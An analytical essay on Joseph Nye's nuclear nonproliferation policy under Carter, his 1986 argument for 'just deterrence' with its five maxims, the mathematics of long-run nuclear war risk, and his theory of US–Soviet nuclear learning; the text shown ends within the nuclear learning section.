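# Joseph Nye on nuclear ethics and nuclear learning, and how he applied them to AI

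## Nye and the Carter administration's nonproliferation policy, 1977–1979

Joseph S. Nye Jr. (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who spent most of his career at Harvard. He is best known for the term "soft power", a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction rather than force or payment. From 1977 to 1979, he was deputy to an under secretary of state under President Jimmy Carter and chaired the National Security Council's group on nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. In office, he tried to slow the spread of nuclear technology against the wishes of the nuclear industry and several American allies. Back at Harvard, he wrote a book on the morality of nuclear weapons (1986), a question that had troubled him in office, and an article on how the United States and the Soviet Union learned to limit nuclear danger (1987). He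 drew on that history again in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security* (2011) and in a 2024 newspaper column about AI.

### Bomb material and the rules around it

Nuclear-armed states keep their weapons mainly to deter attacks by making potential attackers expect unacceptable costs. The United States also extends this protection to allies such as Japan and South Korea, which gives them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

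A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the processes that make them are also used for civilian nuclear power. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and around ninety percent for most bombs, and the same machines can do both. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Used fuel is so radioactive that the plutonium in it is hard to steal or handle. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then be used in fresh reactor fuel or a bomb.

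The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate on disarmament, though France and China did not sign at the time. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which require it to report on its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and to let the agency's inspectors visit to check the reports. In *Should We Cut Our LOSes*, Nye (1980) described the bargain as help with civilian nuclear energy in return for letting the inspectors in. However, inspectors can detect a diversion of nuclear material but cannot stop it, and a member may leave the treaty on three months' notice. In the 1970s India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina all stayed outside the treaty. Separated plutonium makes these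 gaps more dangerous, because a government that already has a stock of it can break with the inspectors and build a weapon quickly.

### The plutonium scare of 1974–1976

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada and heavy water from the United States. American officials had told the Indians a few years earlier that they would regard such a use of American material as a violation. The Indians disagreed, and the agreement was vague enough to allow both interpretations. In a television interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye* (1987), from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Nye said the two governments had talked past each other.

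The 1973 oil embargo had persuaded many governments that they needed large numbers of reactors. They also believed that uranium would run short and that plutonium would have to replace it. Nye recalled in a March 2024 Diplomatic Courier column, *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back*, that some forecasters had expected as many as 46 countries to be reprocessing by 1990. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both reprocessing and enrichment plants. Argentina, watching Brazil, went ahead with a reprocessing plant of its own.

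Nye sat on a commission that challenged forecasts of a uranium shortage. The Ford Foundation sponsored it with the Mitre Corporation, a research organization, and its report came out in early 1977. Much of its case for delaying the use of plutonium fuel was economic. Reprocessing is expensive, so plutonium fuel makes economic sense only when fresh uranium is expensive too, and the commission expected uranium prices to fall. Buyers who feared a shortage had bid prices up, but high prices would lead companies to mine more, which would bring prices back down. The commission also expected reactors to cost much more than governments assumed, so countries would build fewer of them and need less fuel. A country could therefore use its uranium once and store the spent fuel, with the plutonium still in it, under international safeguards. On these assumptions, the world would lose little by waiting,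 and it would avoid a trade in bomb material that nobody knew how to inspect well.

The argument was weaker for a country like Japan, which had few energy resources of its own and wanted a domestic fuel for reasons other than price. This difference caused much of the trouble that followed.

### Giving up plutonium at home

Carter had made nonproliferation a theme of his 1976 campaign, but American policy began to change before he won. On October 28, 1976, President Gerald Ford announced that the United States would go ahead with reprocessing only if the world could overcome the proliferation risks, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Statement by the President on Nuclear Policy* (1976). Ford's officials had also opened talks in London among the nuclear exporters and persuaded South Korea to drop its French plant. Nye acknowledged in 1980 that some of the main elements of Carter's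 policy predated his administration.

Carter went further. He accepted the Ford-Mitre report, and Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, recruited Nye to help turn it into policy. *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (Carter 1977), issued on April 7, put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely. Carter refused federal money or encouragement for the partly built plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, and delayed the breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. He kept the embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and offered foreign customers guaranteed deliveries of American uranium fuel, which would give them less reason to make their own.

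Accounts differ on how far the Barnwell decision was meant as an example. According to a critic's account on PBS, Carter expected it to encourage other nations to follow, but most of the large plutonium programs abroad continued. Nye wrote that nobody had expected all other countries to follow. He argued only that American officials could hardly tell other governments that plutonium was uneconomic and dangerous while starting up a plant of their own. The industry was furious. In the 1987 interview, Nye recalled that a man from a large nuclear company had told him he would do his best to get Nye fired.

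### The compromise over Tokai-mura

The Barnwell decision immediately caused a dispute with Japan, which had just completed a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura, northeast of Tokyo, for about $200 million. American officials had earlier encouraged Japan to build it. Because the fuel came from the United States, the two countries' nuclear agreement gave the American government a say in whether the plant could run. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Costello 2003) traces the dispute through declassified papers. Early in 1977, Vice President Walter Mondale told Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda's government that reprocessing plants were "simply bomb factories". Fukuda called the issue a matter of life and death for Japan, and in July the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, warned of severe and lasting damage to relations.

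A joint team of experts spent two weeks in Japan that summer and found that none of fourteen ways of running the Tokai plant would reliably prevent diversion. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) then gave Carter three options in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*. Japan could run the plant as designed, with advanced inspection equipment; run it as designed on only about 70 tons of fuel, then experiment with "coprocessing", which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium; or wait until engineers had modified the plant so that it never produced pure plutonium. They recommended the second option, while conceding that few people thought coprocessing added much protection. They also prepared an answer to the charge that the United States was treating Tokai and its own plant at Barnwell inconsistently. Barnwell had more than six times Tokai's capacity, the American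 research program did not need its plutonium, and the United States already had experience of reprocessing.

In September the two governments agreed to let the plant run on American-origin fuel for two years, and they later extended the arrangement. Nye defended the outcome in the 1987 interview, arguing that alliances and security guarantees do more than anything else to slow proliferation, so it made no sense to wreck an alliance over a small plant in a country that was not seeking a bomb. That is a reasonable ranking of priorities, but the agreement gave other countries an argument for the same treatment. The three officials had themselves worried about this with Brazil, Pakistan and India, and decades later South Korea was asking why it could not do what Japan did, as the National Security Archive reported in *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018).

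### Exporters, a two-year study and Congress

The London talks aimed to stop exporters from competing for contracts by offering ever more dangerous equipment. Nye twice led the American delegation in 1977. The Soviets wanted to require full-scope safeguards, meaning that a customer had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, not only the imported ones. The French refused, and the Americans settled for less. In September 1977 fifteen countries accepted the guidelines of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including restraint in the sale of sensitive plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency published the guidelines in 1978.

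In his Diplomatic Courier column, Nye wrote that France and Germany suspended their controversial exports soon afterwards. But Germany and Brazil had refused to give up the sensitive parts of their deal, and technical problems later did much to undo it.

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation was Nye's idea. It opened with a large conference in Washington in 1977, and its working groups spent the next two years studying uranium supplies, reprocessing and safeguards. Officially it was a technical exercise, but Nye also wanted it to bring foreign ministries and the staffs of presidents and prime ministers into nuclear policy. In many countries, an atomic energy ministry close to the industry made that policy more or less alone, and these other officials were more likely to see a security problem. Nye also needed to calm the allies whom Carter's announcement had angered, and a study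 gave everyone a reason to wait.

The evaluation produced few formal results. The participants did not rank fuel cycles by their proliferation risk and found no technical fix for reprocessing. According to the National Security Archive, not all of them accepted the American view that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors was uneconomic. Nye (1981), in *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime*, cited a more favorable assessment from a trade newsletter, whose writer considered the finding that such recycling was uneconomic to be the main American victory. Nye also warned readers that his responsibility for the policy might bias his judgment. That warning is most relevant to his claim that the evaluation put proliferation on other governments' agendas, because he is the main source for it.

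The administration had drafted its own export law in early 1977, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act that Congress passed in 1978 was stricter than Nye wanted. It required full-scope safeguards in countries that bought American nuclear fuel, and American consent before anyone reprocessed it. It also called for new terms in existing agreements, so Congress seemed to be settling by law questions that the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation was still studying.

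India was the test of the new rule. Carter visited in January 1978 and offered help with the Indian nuclear program, even with a heavy water plant, if India put all its facilities under inspection. The Indians refused. By Nye's account, they had come to associate full-scope safeguards with the NPT, which they regarded as discriminatory. In 1980 the administration pushed through two more fuel shipments for the reactors at Tarapur over the objections of Senator John Glenn and others. Nye, who had left office, saw the point of the shipments, since a government that threatens to cut off supplies has some leverage, which it loses if it carries out the threat.

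### Pakistan

Pakistan's leaders wanted a bomb before these policies existed. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek one after Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India, and by 1973 his government was negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, according to the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). India's test made him more determined. Nye flew to Pakistan quietly in mid-1977 to offer help with energy if the government would drop the suspicious parts of its nuclear program. He remembered being welcomed cordially but not succeeding. In July the army overthrew Bhutto, and his successor, General Zia-ul-Haq, kept the program going.

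Nye had more success in Paris. French officials had argued that the sale was legitimate and that cancelling it would ruin France's reputation as a reliable exporter. Nye persuaded American intelligence officials to release evidence of a Pakistani weapons program in a form that hid its source. According to his 1987 interview, he showed it in July 1977 to a key French official, who replied that if it was true, France would have to change its position. Nye concluded that the information had persuaded the French and that people who credited American pressure were wrong.

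The sequence of events does not quite support his account. British officials had heard early in 1977, months before the meeting, that the French were willing to cancel, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (1977). The French made the final decision only in 1978. By then they had offered Zia a modified plant whose product would mix uranium with plutonium and so be useless for a weapon. In the account that the National Security Archive follows, Zia's refusal convinced them that he wanted a bomb. Nye's evidence may well have helped, but the French already had doubts when he showed it to them. Looking back, Nye also did not think the United States had cut aid to Pakistan in late 1977, but it had done so that September.

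Pakistan was also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and Pakistani agents were buying the parts abroad, sometimes claiming they were for textile plants. American analysts had assumed since 1974 that Pakistan would use plutonium. In an April 1978 study that did not consider enrichment, the CIA judged that even a crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. On October 2, 1978, with the French plant project over, Vance told the Pakistanis that American aid could resume. Four days later Nye briefed Senator Glenn on signs of a centrifuge program.

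American diplomats tried to stop the purchases, protesting to supplier governments about 300 times over three years, according to the Wilson Center. But much of what Khan's network bought had ordinary industrial uses, and by January 1979 intelligence officials thought that Pakistan might already have the main missing components. The law forced another aid cutoff that April, but Nye recalled that the sums were so small that the Pakistanis hardly cared. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter offered Zia $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts".

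Nye argued in 1987 that losing the French reprocessing plant encouraged Pakistan to speed up its work on uranium enrichment, which it had already planned to use as a backup. The dates support the claim about earlier planning, since Dutch officials already suspected Khan of spying in 1975. Nye also argued that the cancellation bought time and avoided an open violation of safeguards at an inspected plant. American estimates give some support to the claim about time. In 1975, intelligence analysts thought Pakistan could have a plutonium device as early as 1978 if it got a reprocessing plant. In January 1979, they expected a plutonium device by 1982 and a test with enriched uranium in 1983 or, more likely, 1984. However, 1978 was only the earliest date that was technically possible, so the true delay may have been shorter than the gap between the estimates suggests.

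Critics said that the policy amounted to denial, and that denial drives determined states to build for themselves. Nye answered that nonproliferation has to "walk on two legs", meaning that a government must restrict other states' capabilities and also reassure those states so that they want a bomb less. He pointed to South Korea and Taiwan, where American protection came with a demand to stay non-nuclear, and to Libya, which had wanted a bomb for years but could not get the means. His reply works well for states that depended on the United States for their defense, although Carter weakened it by planning to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. It does not work for Pakistan, because Zia wanted a guarantee against attack by India and the Americans were not willing to give one, which left little besides denial and modest aid. Nye thought that Pakistan's turn to enrichment was inevitable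 once India had tested. If he was right, the policy could at most delay Pakistan. Cleary reviewed American efforts in Pakistan, Brazil, South Korea and Iran in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, and doubted that the United States can usually talk countries out of plants for making nuclear fuel.

### How the policy looks from later

The policy failed in India and Pakistan, the two South Asian states that worried Nye most. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, days after India resumed testing. The policy did better in Taiwan, where American pressure generally succeeded in curbing a weapons program. Its success in South Africa was temporary. The Soviets reported an apparent test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, and American officials pressed South Africa not to test. Nye believed that South Africa built no weapon while he was in office, but it had one within a decade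 and later gave it up.

The economic forecast has held up best. The price of uranium fell after 1980 and stayed low through the 1990s. President Ronald Reagan lifted the restrictions on reprocessing in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not return to the United States. In *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, written for a group that campaigns against reprocessing, Clements (2024) blamed financial and technical obstacles. Japan is the stronger test, because its leaders had called plutonium a necessity. Its Monju breeder reactor ran for 250 days in more than twenty years before the government decided in 2016 to close it. The National Security Archive reported that by 2017 Japan owned 48 tons of separated plutonium with no clear use for it. Some of Carter's advisers had predicted this surplus. Japan went on reprocessing despite the poor economics, with long-term American consent from 1988.

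Falling uranium prices and costly reactors would have slowed the plutonium trade under any president, and Nye said in 1987 that the US nuclear industry's troubles had begun for reasons unrelated to Carter. More plausibly, the policy reduced the number of countries that bought reprocessing plants in the years before those prices became obvious. Its most lasting result is the supplier guidelines, which Nye said in 2024 were still holding.

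Nye liked to measure the success of nonproliferation against President John F. Kennedy's 1963 warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) gives Kennedy's figure as up to twenty nuclear states within a decade, but a year later Nye put it at 25 by the 1970s. There were eight nuclear states in 1986 and there are nine now, because Pakistan and North Korea have joined the list and South Africa has left it. The comparison is good evidence that the NPT, American security guarantees and the caution of governments that could have built a bomb but did not helped to limit proliferation. It is much weaker evidence for the 1977 policy, because Kennedy was speaking of the 1970s and most of that decade was over when Nye took office. By then, six states had tested a weapon and Israel was widely believed to have one.

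## Nuclear Ethics: when deterrence can be justified

In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), Nye argued that a government may threaten to use weapons that would kill millions of innocent people, but only if its purpose is self-defense, it accepts limits on its means, and it works to make nuclear war less likely. He called this "just deterrence", after the just war tradition, which goes back to Augustine and addresses when killing in war is permissible.

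### The debate of the early 1980s

Nye wrote the book after several tense years. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Reagan was carrying out the largest American military buildup in peacetime, and the two superpowers held no summit until 1985. By 1986 they had 64,000 nuclear warheads between them, according to The New Republic. Millions of people joined street protests as part of a movement to freeze the arms race.

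The journalist Jonathan Schell supplied much of the moral argument in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He described how a full-scale nuclear war might destroy much of the ozone layer, blind animals and insects, kill crops and so end the human species. He did not think extinction was certain, but he thought people had no right to risk it.

The churches disagreed about deterrence. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted it for the time being on three conditions. According to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, governments had to reject plans to fight a nuclear war, avoid seeking nuclear superiority, and treat deterrence as a step toward disarmament. The United Methodist bishops rejected deterrence outright in 1986.

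Harvard's president asked five professors, including Nye, and a graduate student named Scott Sagan to study the problem of nuclear weapons. Their book, *Living with Nuclear Weapons*, angered people who wanted to abolish the weapons. A longer Harvard project on how to avoid nuclear war followed. In *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War*, Allison, Carnesale and Nye (1986) complained that both left and right were preoccupied with the number and type of weapons. Each side could still destroy the other whether the United States completed Reagan's buildup or both sides halved their arsenals. The three men wanted to know what else made a nuclear war more or less likely. None of this work dealt directly with ethics, so Nye, who had studied moral philosophy at Oxford, taught a seminar on nuclear ethics and turned it into a book.

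### The crystal ball and the usability paradox

Nye compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball. If Europe's rulers in August 1914 could have seen 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires gone, they might not have gone to war. Nuclear weapons give leaders that kind of foresight because nobody can doubt what a nuclear war would do. Nye thought deterrence had contributed to the longest period without war between great powers since the modern state system began, but he knew this was hard to prove. In a 2023 interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, he imagined putting up a "No Elephants" sign on his front door. Finding no elephants in his house would show that the sign worked only if elephants that could read had been likely to come in.

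Deterrence can also fail, and Nye described a difficulty in preventing this that he called the usability paradox. Nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect of their use. But steps that make use more believable, such as smaller weapons or faster launch procedures, also make it more likely that someone will use one by choice or by accident. And if nuclear war becomes very unlikely, a government that no longer fears escalation may be more willing to start a conventional war.

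Strategists disagreed about how usable nuclear weapons must be to deter an attack. Reagan's officials wanted to be able to defeat the Soviets at every level of nuclear conflict. Others, such as McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, thought that large arsenals deter simply by existing, because no leader can be sure where a war would stop. Nye was closer to Bundy and wrote that history had shown deterrence does not need a very high probability of use. But he wanted some capacity for limited nuclear strikes in case deterrence failed. The Virginia Quarterly Review essay presents this position as uneasy, since Nye doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited.

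### Intentions, means and consequences

A French diplomat once told Nye that moral questions in foreign policy were too vague to handle, so he considered only the interests of France. Nye thought this was itself a profound moral decision. Nye himself judged a policy by its intentions, means and consequences together.

Nye wanted to avoid the extremes of two philosophical traditions. Followers of Immanuel Kant judge an act mainly by whether it respects moral rules, and a strict Kantian might refuse to torture a terrorist to get the code that would save a city from a nuclear bomb. Utilitarians judge an act by its results, so a strict utilitarian might jail a man he knows to be innocent to deter thieves. Nye, who described himself as an "institutional consequentialist", judged mainly by results but included the long-term damage that an act does to rules and institutions. Jailing the innocent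 man might prevent some thefts, but it would also weaken the courts that protect everyone else.

This method has no formula for cases where good consequences require bad means. Nye instead asked decision-makers to reason carefully. They should be consistent, guard against favoring their own side, start from a presumption in favor of rules and rights, and distrust any benefit that depends on a long chain of uncertain events.

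Deterrence raises a moral problem even before anyone fires a weapon, because a government that means its threat intends to do something terrible if attacked. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, pointed out that this apparently evil intention may prevent a serious offense without harming anyone. The philosopher Anthony Kenny thought the intention was still wrong, on the principle that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. Nye's method cannot settle this dispute, because he treated the rule against killing the innocent as a strong presumption that consequences could in principle outweigh, and someone like Kenny does not accept that they can.

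### The five maxims

Nye drew five maxims from his three dimensions of intentions, means and consequences. The maxim on intentions is that self-defense is a just but limited cause. The two on means are that governments should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons and should minimize harm to innocent people. The two on consequences are that governments should reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term and their reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

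The limit on self-defense rules out a crusade against communism, however well meant. It does allow a state to defend its allies, which Nye also favored because protected allies have less reason to build their own bombs. But he preferred to protect them with soldiers. In his view, the small American force in Berlin was there to ensure that an attack on the city would kill Americans and draw the United States into the war. He thought that critics, who said for forty years that the force could not defend Berlin, misunderstood this purpose. He applied the same reasoning to North Korea's growing arsenal, and opposed returning short-range American nuclear weapons to South Korea while American troops could serve the same purpose.

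The rule against treating nuclear weapons as normal was a reason to oppose battlefield weapons such as the Honest John, a rocket that American forces carried on trucks from 1954 to 1982, and Nye welcomed their retirement. Small weapons may kill fewer civilians than large ones, but commanders are also tempted to use them early, and the war may then grow.

Nye's maxims conflict over no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war. The promise would reduce reliance on the weapons, but it might also frighten allies into building their own or tempt an enemy to attack those allies. Nye favored it in principle and thought the United States should have adopted it in the 1990s, when tensions were low. By 2023 he thought any change had to depend on its effect on allies. Officials can use the maxims to decide what to weigh, but two officials who agree on all five can still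 reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how allies and enemies will react.

Nye also set out a ten-point agenda that begins with a credible nuclear deterrent and stronger conventional forces. Most of the rest concerns accidents, misunderstandings and crises, including ways to end a war that has already started. This emphasis follows from the Harvard project's division of the debate into three camps. "Hawks" feared weakness and wanted more or better weapons, "doves" feared that the weapons would provoke an attack, and "owls" worried most about stress, confusion and organizational failure in a crisis. Nye's agenda mostly addresses the owls' concerns, though he warned that owls could be too cautious to act when they had to.

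### Is nuclear war inevitable?

If nuclear war is bound to happen eventually, the good consequences of deterrence are only temporary, and Nye's case largely fails. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". No nuclear war happened that decade, but the argument does not depend on his date. A small risk of war becomes a large one if it continues for long enough, just as the chance of getting heads at least once rises from 50 percent with one coin flip to 99.9 percent with ten.

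Nye gave the example of a 1 percent risk of war every forty years, which he said becomes 99 percent after 8,000 years. The correct figure is about 87 percent, because 8,000 years contain 200 such periods and the chance of avoiding war in all of them is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. The risk would take about 18,300 years to reach 99 percent. The mistake does not affect the argument on either side.

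Nye's main reply was that, unlike with coin flips, what happens in one year changes the odds of war in the next. He thought the risk was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the year before. According to a Kirkus review, he also noted in the 1986 book that many arms races since 1850 had not led to war.

Nye was right that years, unlike coin tosses, can influence one another, but that is not enough to defeat the argument. The chance of avoiding war over many years is found by multiplying together each year's chance of avoiding it, given that no war has happened yet. This holds even if each year influences the next, because each year's figure already reflects what came before. If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, the chance of avoiding war indefinitely shrinks toward zero. Nye therefore needs the risk to keep falling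 toward zero. But one year's events can also raise the risk in later years, for instance if a crisis leaves both sides more hostile or an arms control treaty breaks down.

The physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, showed what a falling risk could achieve. In Harper's forum *Is There A Way Out?* (1985), he supposed a 1 percent risk of nuclear war in the first year and a cut of one fifth every year after that. The yearly risks are then 1 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on, and the whole endless series adds up to 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5 percent. (The exact chance of war is 4.9 percent, because simple addition counts some futures twice.) The result depends heavily on how fast the risk falls:

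| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|
| 1 percent, never falling | 50 percent within 69 years |
| 1 percent, falling by a fifth each year | 5 percent for all time |
| 1 percent, falling by a twentieth each year | 18 percent for all time |
| 1 percent, falling by a hundredth each year | 63 percent for all time |
| 0.1 percent, never falling | 63 percent within 1,000 years |

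The last row is close to what would happen if governments followed Garwin's schedule for ten years and then stopped. The schedule is also very demanding. If governments had started it in 1985, they would have had to cut the risk to about one in 480,000 by 2023. That year, in an essay that also discussed Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, Nye again quoted Garwin's 5 percent and wrote that people can "live moral lives with that probability". Garwin's calculation proves that nuclear war is not mathematically inevitable, but it doesn't estimate the actual risk, and Nye came close to using it as if it did.

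Nye suggested that the years since 1945 made the higher estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war unlikely, and this is correct for very high ones. With a 5 percent yearly risk, the world would have had only a 2 percent chance of going 77 years without a nuclear war. But with a 1 percent risk, the chance would have been 46 percent, so the historical record is little help in telling a 1 percent risk from a much smaller one.

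The usability paradox may also limit how far the risk can fall. Robert Johansen, a political scientist at the same Harper's forum, argued that deterrence must have some chance of failing or it would cease to deter. This is only partly right, because deterrence requires a potential attacker to expect retaliation, and he can still expect it even if attacks become extremely rare. But Nye also relied on the fear that a crisis might get out of control, and a government cannot remove that danger entirely and still benefit from the fear of it.

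### What the living owe to later generations

Schell's objection concerned the size of the loss. In *The Fate of the Earth*, he treated the cancellation of all future generations as a "second death", separate from the deaths of everyone now alive. He regarded that loss as infinite and argued that even a small chance of it is infinitely bad, because a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that people must act as if a nuclear war were certain to end the species.

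Nye refused to add up the interests of unknown people over thousands of years, since nobody knows what they will value or what risks they will accept. He thought the living owe later generations roughly equal access to important values such as life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. This requires a high chance of survival, but not removing every risk. He also thought survival was not the only value. A country that disarmed alone to ensure its survival might lose its freedom and then be attacked anyway.

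Schell's own account of disarmament further weakens his argument. He acknowledged that nobody can unlearn how to build nuclear weapons and that governments might rebuild their arsenals within months, so a disarmed world would also carry some risk of extinction. If every risk of extinction is infinitely bad, Schell's rule rules out disarmament as well as deterrence, and the only sensible course is to ask which carries the smaller risk, as Nye wanted to do.

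Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at Nottingham, made an objection that does not depend on infinities. In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, Rendall (2007) assumed that deterrence makes war less likely. Each generation then enjoys the safety until war breaks out, and the survivors and their descendants suffer the consequences. Nye had written that Russian roulette with a hundred chambers is very different from roulette with six. Rendall answered that this is true only for someone who plays a few times, and that nuclear states play every day for decades.

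Nye's own standard supports Rendall here. If the yearly risk stays at 0.1 percent, a person who lives for eighty years faces about an 8 percent chance of nuclear war, but there is a 63 percent chance of war within the next thousand years. People who would be born after that do not have roughly equal access to life. Nye's view of what people owe the future is therefore consistent with deterrence only if governments follow his fifth maxim and keep reducing their reliance on nuclear weapons. They might have to lower the risk to one in 100 million a year, about the odds of an extinction-level asteroid impact, which the engineer Martin Hellman wrote would be an acceptable failure rate. Garwin's schedule would take 62 years to reach that rate.

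In practice, Nye and Rendall held fairly similar positions. Rendall thought total disarmament might fail because states could rearm during a conflict, so he proposed that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each.

### Hostages and new nuclear states

The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying babies to the bumpers of cars to make people drive more carefully. Nye replied that the comparison was inaccurate, since citizens living under deterrence do not suffer as the babies would. His reply misses the main point. Ramsey's image is disturbing because the drivers use innocent people as hostages, which would be wrong even if the babies slept through the journey.

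Nye had a better answer in his third maxim. In a June 1986 article for The Christian Science Monitor, *Five conditions for a just nuclear deterrent*, he argued that the United States should stop aiming missiles at Soviet cities, and that this would probably not weaken deterrence much. But many military targets are in or near cities. The Virginia Quarterly Review essay reported that analysts had counted sixty in Moscow alone. Ramsey himself defended deterrence by arguing that a government could aim only at military targets, and that fear of unintended civilian deaths would still deter the enemy. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this kind of reasoning "double-think about double effect".

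Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, argued that if the crystal ball made the superpowers careful, it should also make regional rivals careful, so the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. Nye replied that some regions have more civil wars and coups, weaker civilian control of the military and less secure communications, which make an accident or unauthorized launch more likely. He added that a state close to getting a bomb enters a "valley of vulnerability", in which its enemies have a reason to attack before it succeeds. These are good reasons to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, but they do not show that the existing nuclear states are safe. Rendall noted that the superpowers had been lucky to avoid blundering into war during the Cold War.

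### Nye's return to the subject in 2023

At Sagan's request, Nye reconsidered the book for a 2023 symposium in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. He acknowledged Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the rise of China, and the new dangers that cyberattacks and artificial intelligence pose to the control of nuclear weapons, but he kept the usability paradox, the five maxims and the ten-point agenda. If Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, he wanted a devastating but non-nuclear response against Russian forces there, to reinforce the norm against nuclear use.

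Nye did change his emphasis on how to protect civilians. In 1986 he presented changing targets as the safer way to reduce the risk to them, but in 2023 he wrote that protecting them depended more on preventing nuclear war than on changing targets.

The symposium's *Introduction* says that Sagan accepted much of Nye's position but thought Nye had overlooked changes that increase the dangers and also make more just policies possible. One change is that modern weapons are accurate enough to hit military targets with much smaller warheads than Cold War missiles carried. Sagan therefore wanted the United States to rule out attacks on civilians altogether, even in retaliation for attacks on American civilians. He also wanted a more serious effort at disarmament, partly because non-nuclear states cooperate more against proliferation when they see such an effort.

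Sharon Weiner, another contributor, doubted that leaders control deterrence as well as its defenders assume. She attributed part of the long nuclear peace to luck and argued that citizens should have a real say in whether to keep taking the risk.

Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, rejected the idea that nuclear deterrence can be just. In *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence*, Rohlfing (2023) praised Nye's five maxims but argued that deterrence breaks every one of them. Her best example is the rule against treating nuclear weapons as normal. To make their threats believable, governments buy the weapons, train crews, choose targets and rehearse launches, as they do with any other weapon. She called this a "usability trap". Nye could reply that governments can train routinely and still be very reluctant to use the weapons,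 and the absence of nuclear use in war for nearly eight decades supports him.

Rohlfing also argued that no security system is acceptable if its failure could end civilization, however unlikely the failure. She proposed a legal ban on nuclear weapons, with strict international control of the technology. She estimated that this would take a generation or more. Governments would need some policy for their existing weapons in the meantime. Nye wrote his maxims for that period, but he gave no date or test for when it should end.

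## Nuclear learning: how the superpowers built rules after Hiroshima and Cuba

The United States and the Soviet Union followed some common rules even as they spent four decades preparing for war with each other. Their armies avoided fighting each other directly, their navies followed a code for close encounters at sea, and their diplomats worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) asked why rivals who distrusted each other would accept such limits. He argued that both governments had slowly changed their beliefs about nuclear weapons and, with them, their view of their own interests, a process he called nuclear learning.

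### Two theories and two kinds of learning

Realists such as Waltz point out that no world government protects states from one another. They conclude that each state relies on its own power and keeps a rule only while it gains from doing so. Liberal scholars of international relations agree that states pursue their interests, but they think trade, institutions and contacts among officials and scientists can change what leaders believe those interests are. In the 1980s most scholars explained US-Soviet relations by realism alone and used liberal theory only for economic questions. Nye, who had helped develop the liberal approach in the 1970s, thought both were needed to explain the superpowers' behavior. Realism explained their rivalry and how each reacted to the other's forces, while liberal theory could explain changes in their aims and how one agreement made the next easier.

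Nye borrowed the idea of a security regime, a set of tacit or written rules that restrains rival states in some area of security. Some of these rules are broad, such as the one against direct combat, and others are specific, such as the ban on aiming guns at the other navy's ships in a mock attack. Nye looked for smaller regimes in separate areas because he did not think a single regime governed the whole US-Soviet relationship. These smaller regimes might exist even while the two governments quarreled about everything else.

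In simple learning, a government changes its means and keeps its goal. The US Air Force had doubted that it could safely keep missiles on trains inside a garrison, but a Pentagon official told Nye that the service changed its mind after watching the Soviets do this with their SS-24 missile. The goal was still a missile force that could survive an attack. In complex learning, a new understanding of cause and effect leads a government to revise its goals and priorities. *Nuclear Learning in Pakistan since 1998* (Salik, 2015) quotes the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. A government that accepts this has a reason to care whether its enemy feels safe, since a frightened enemy may strike first.

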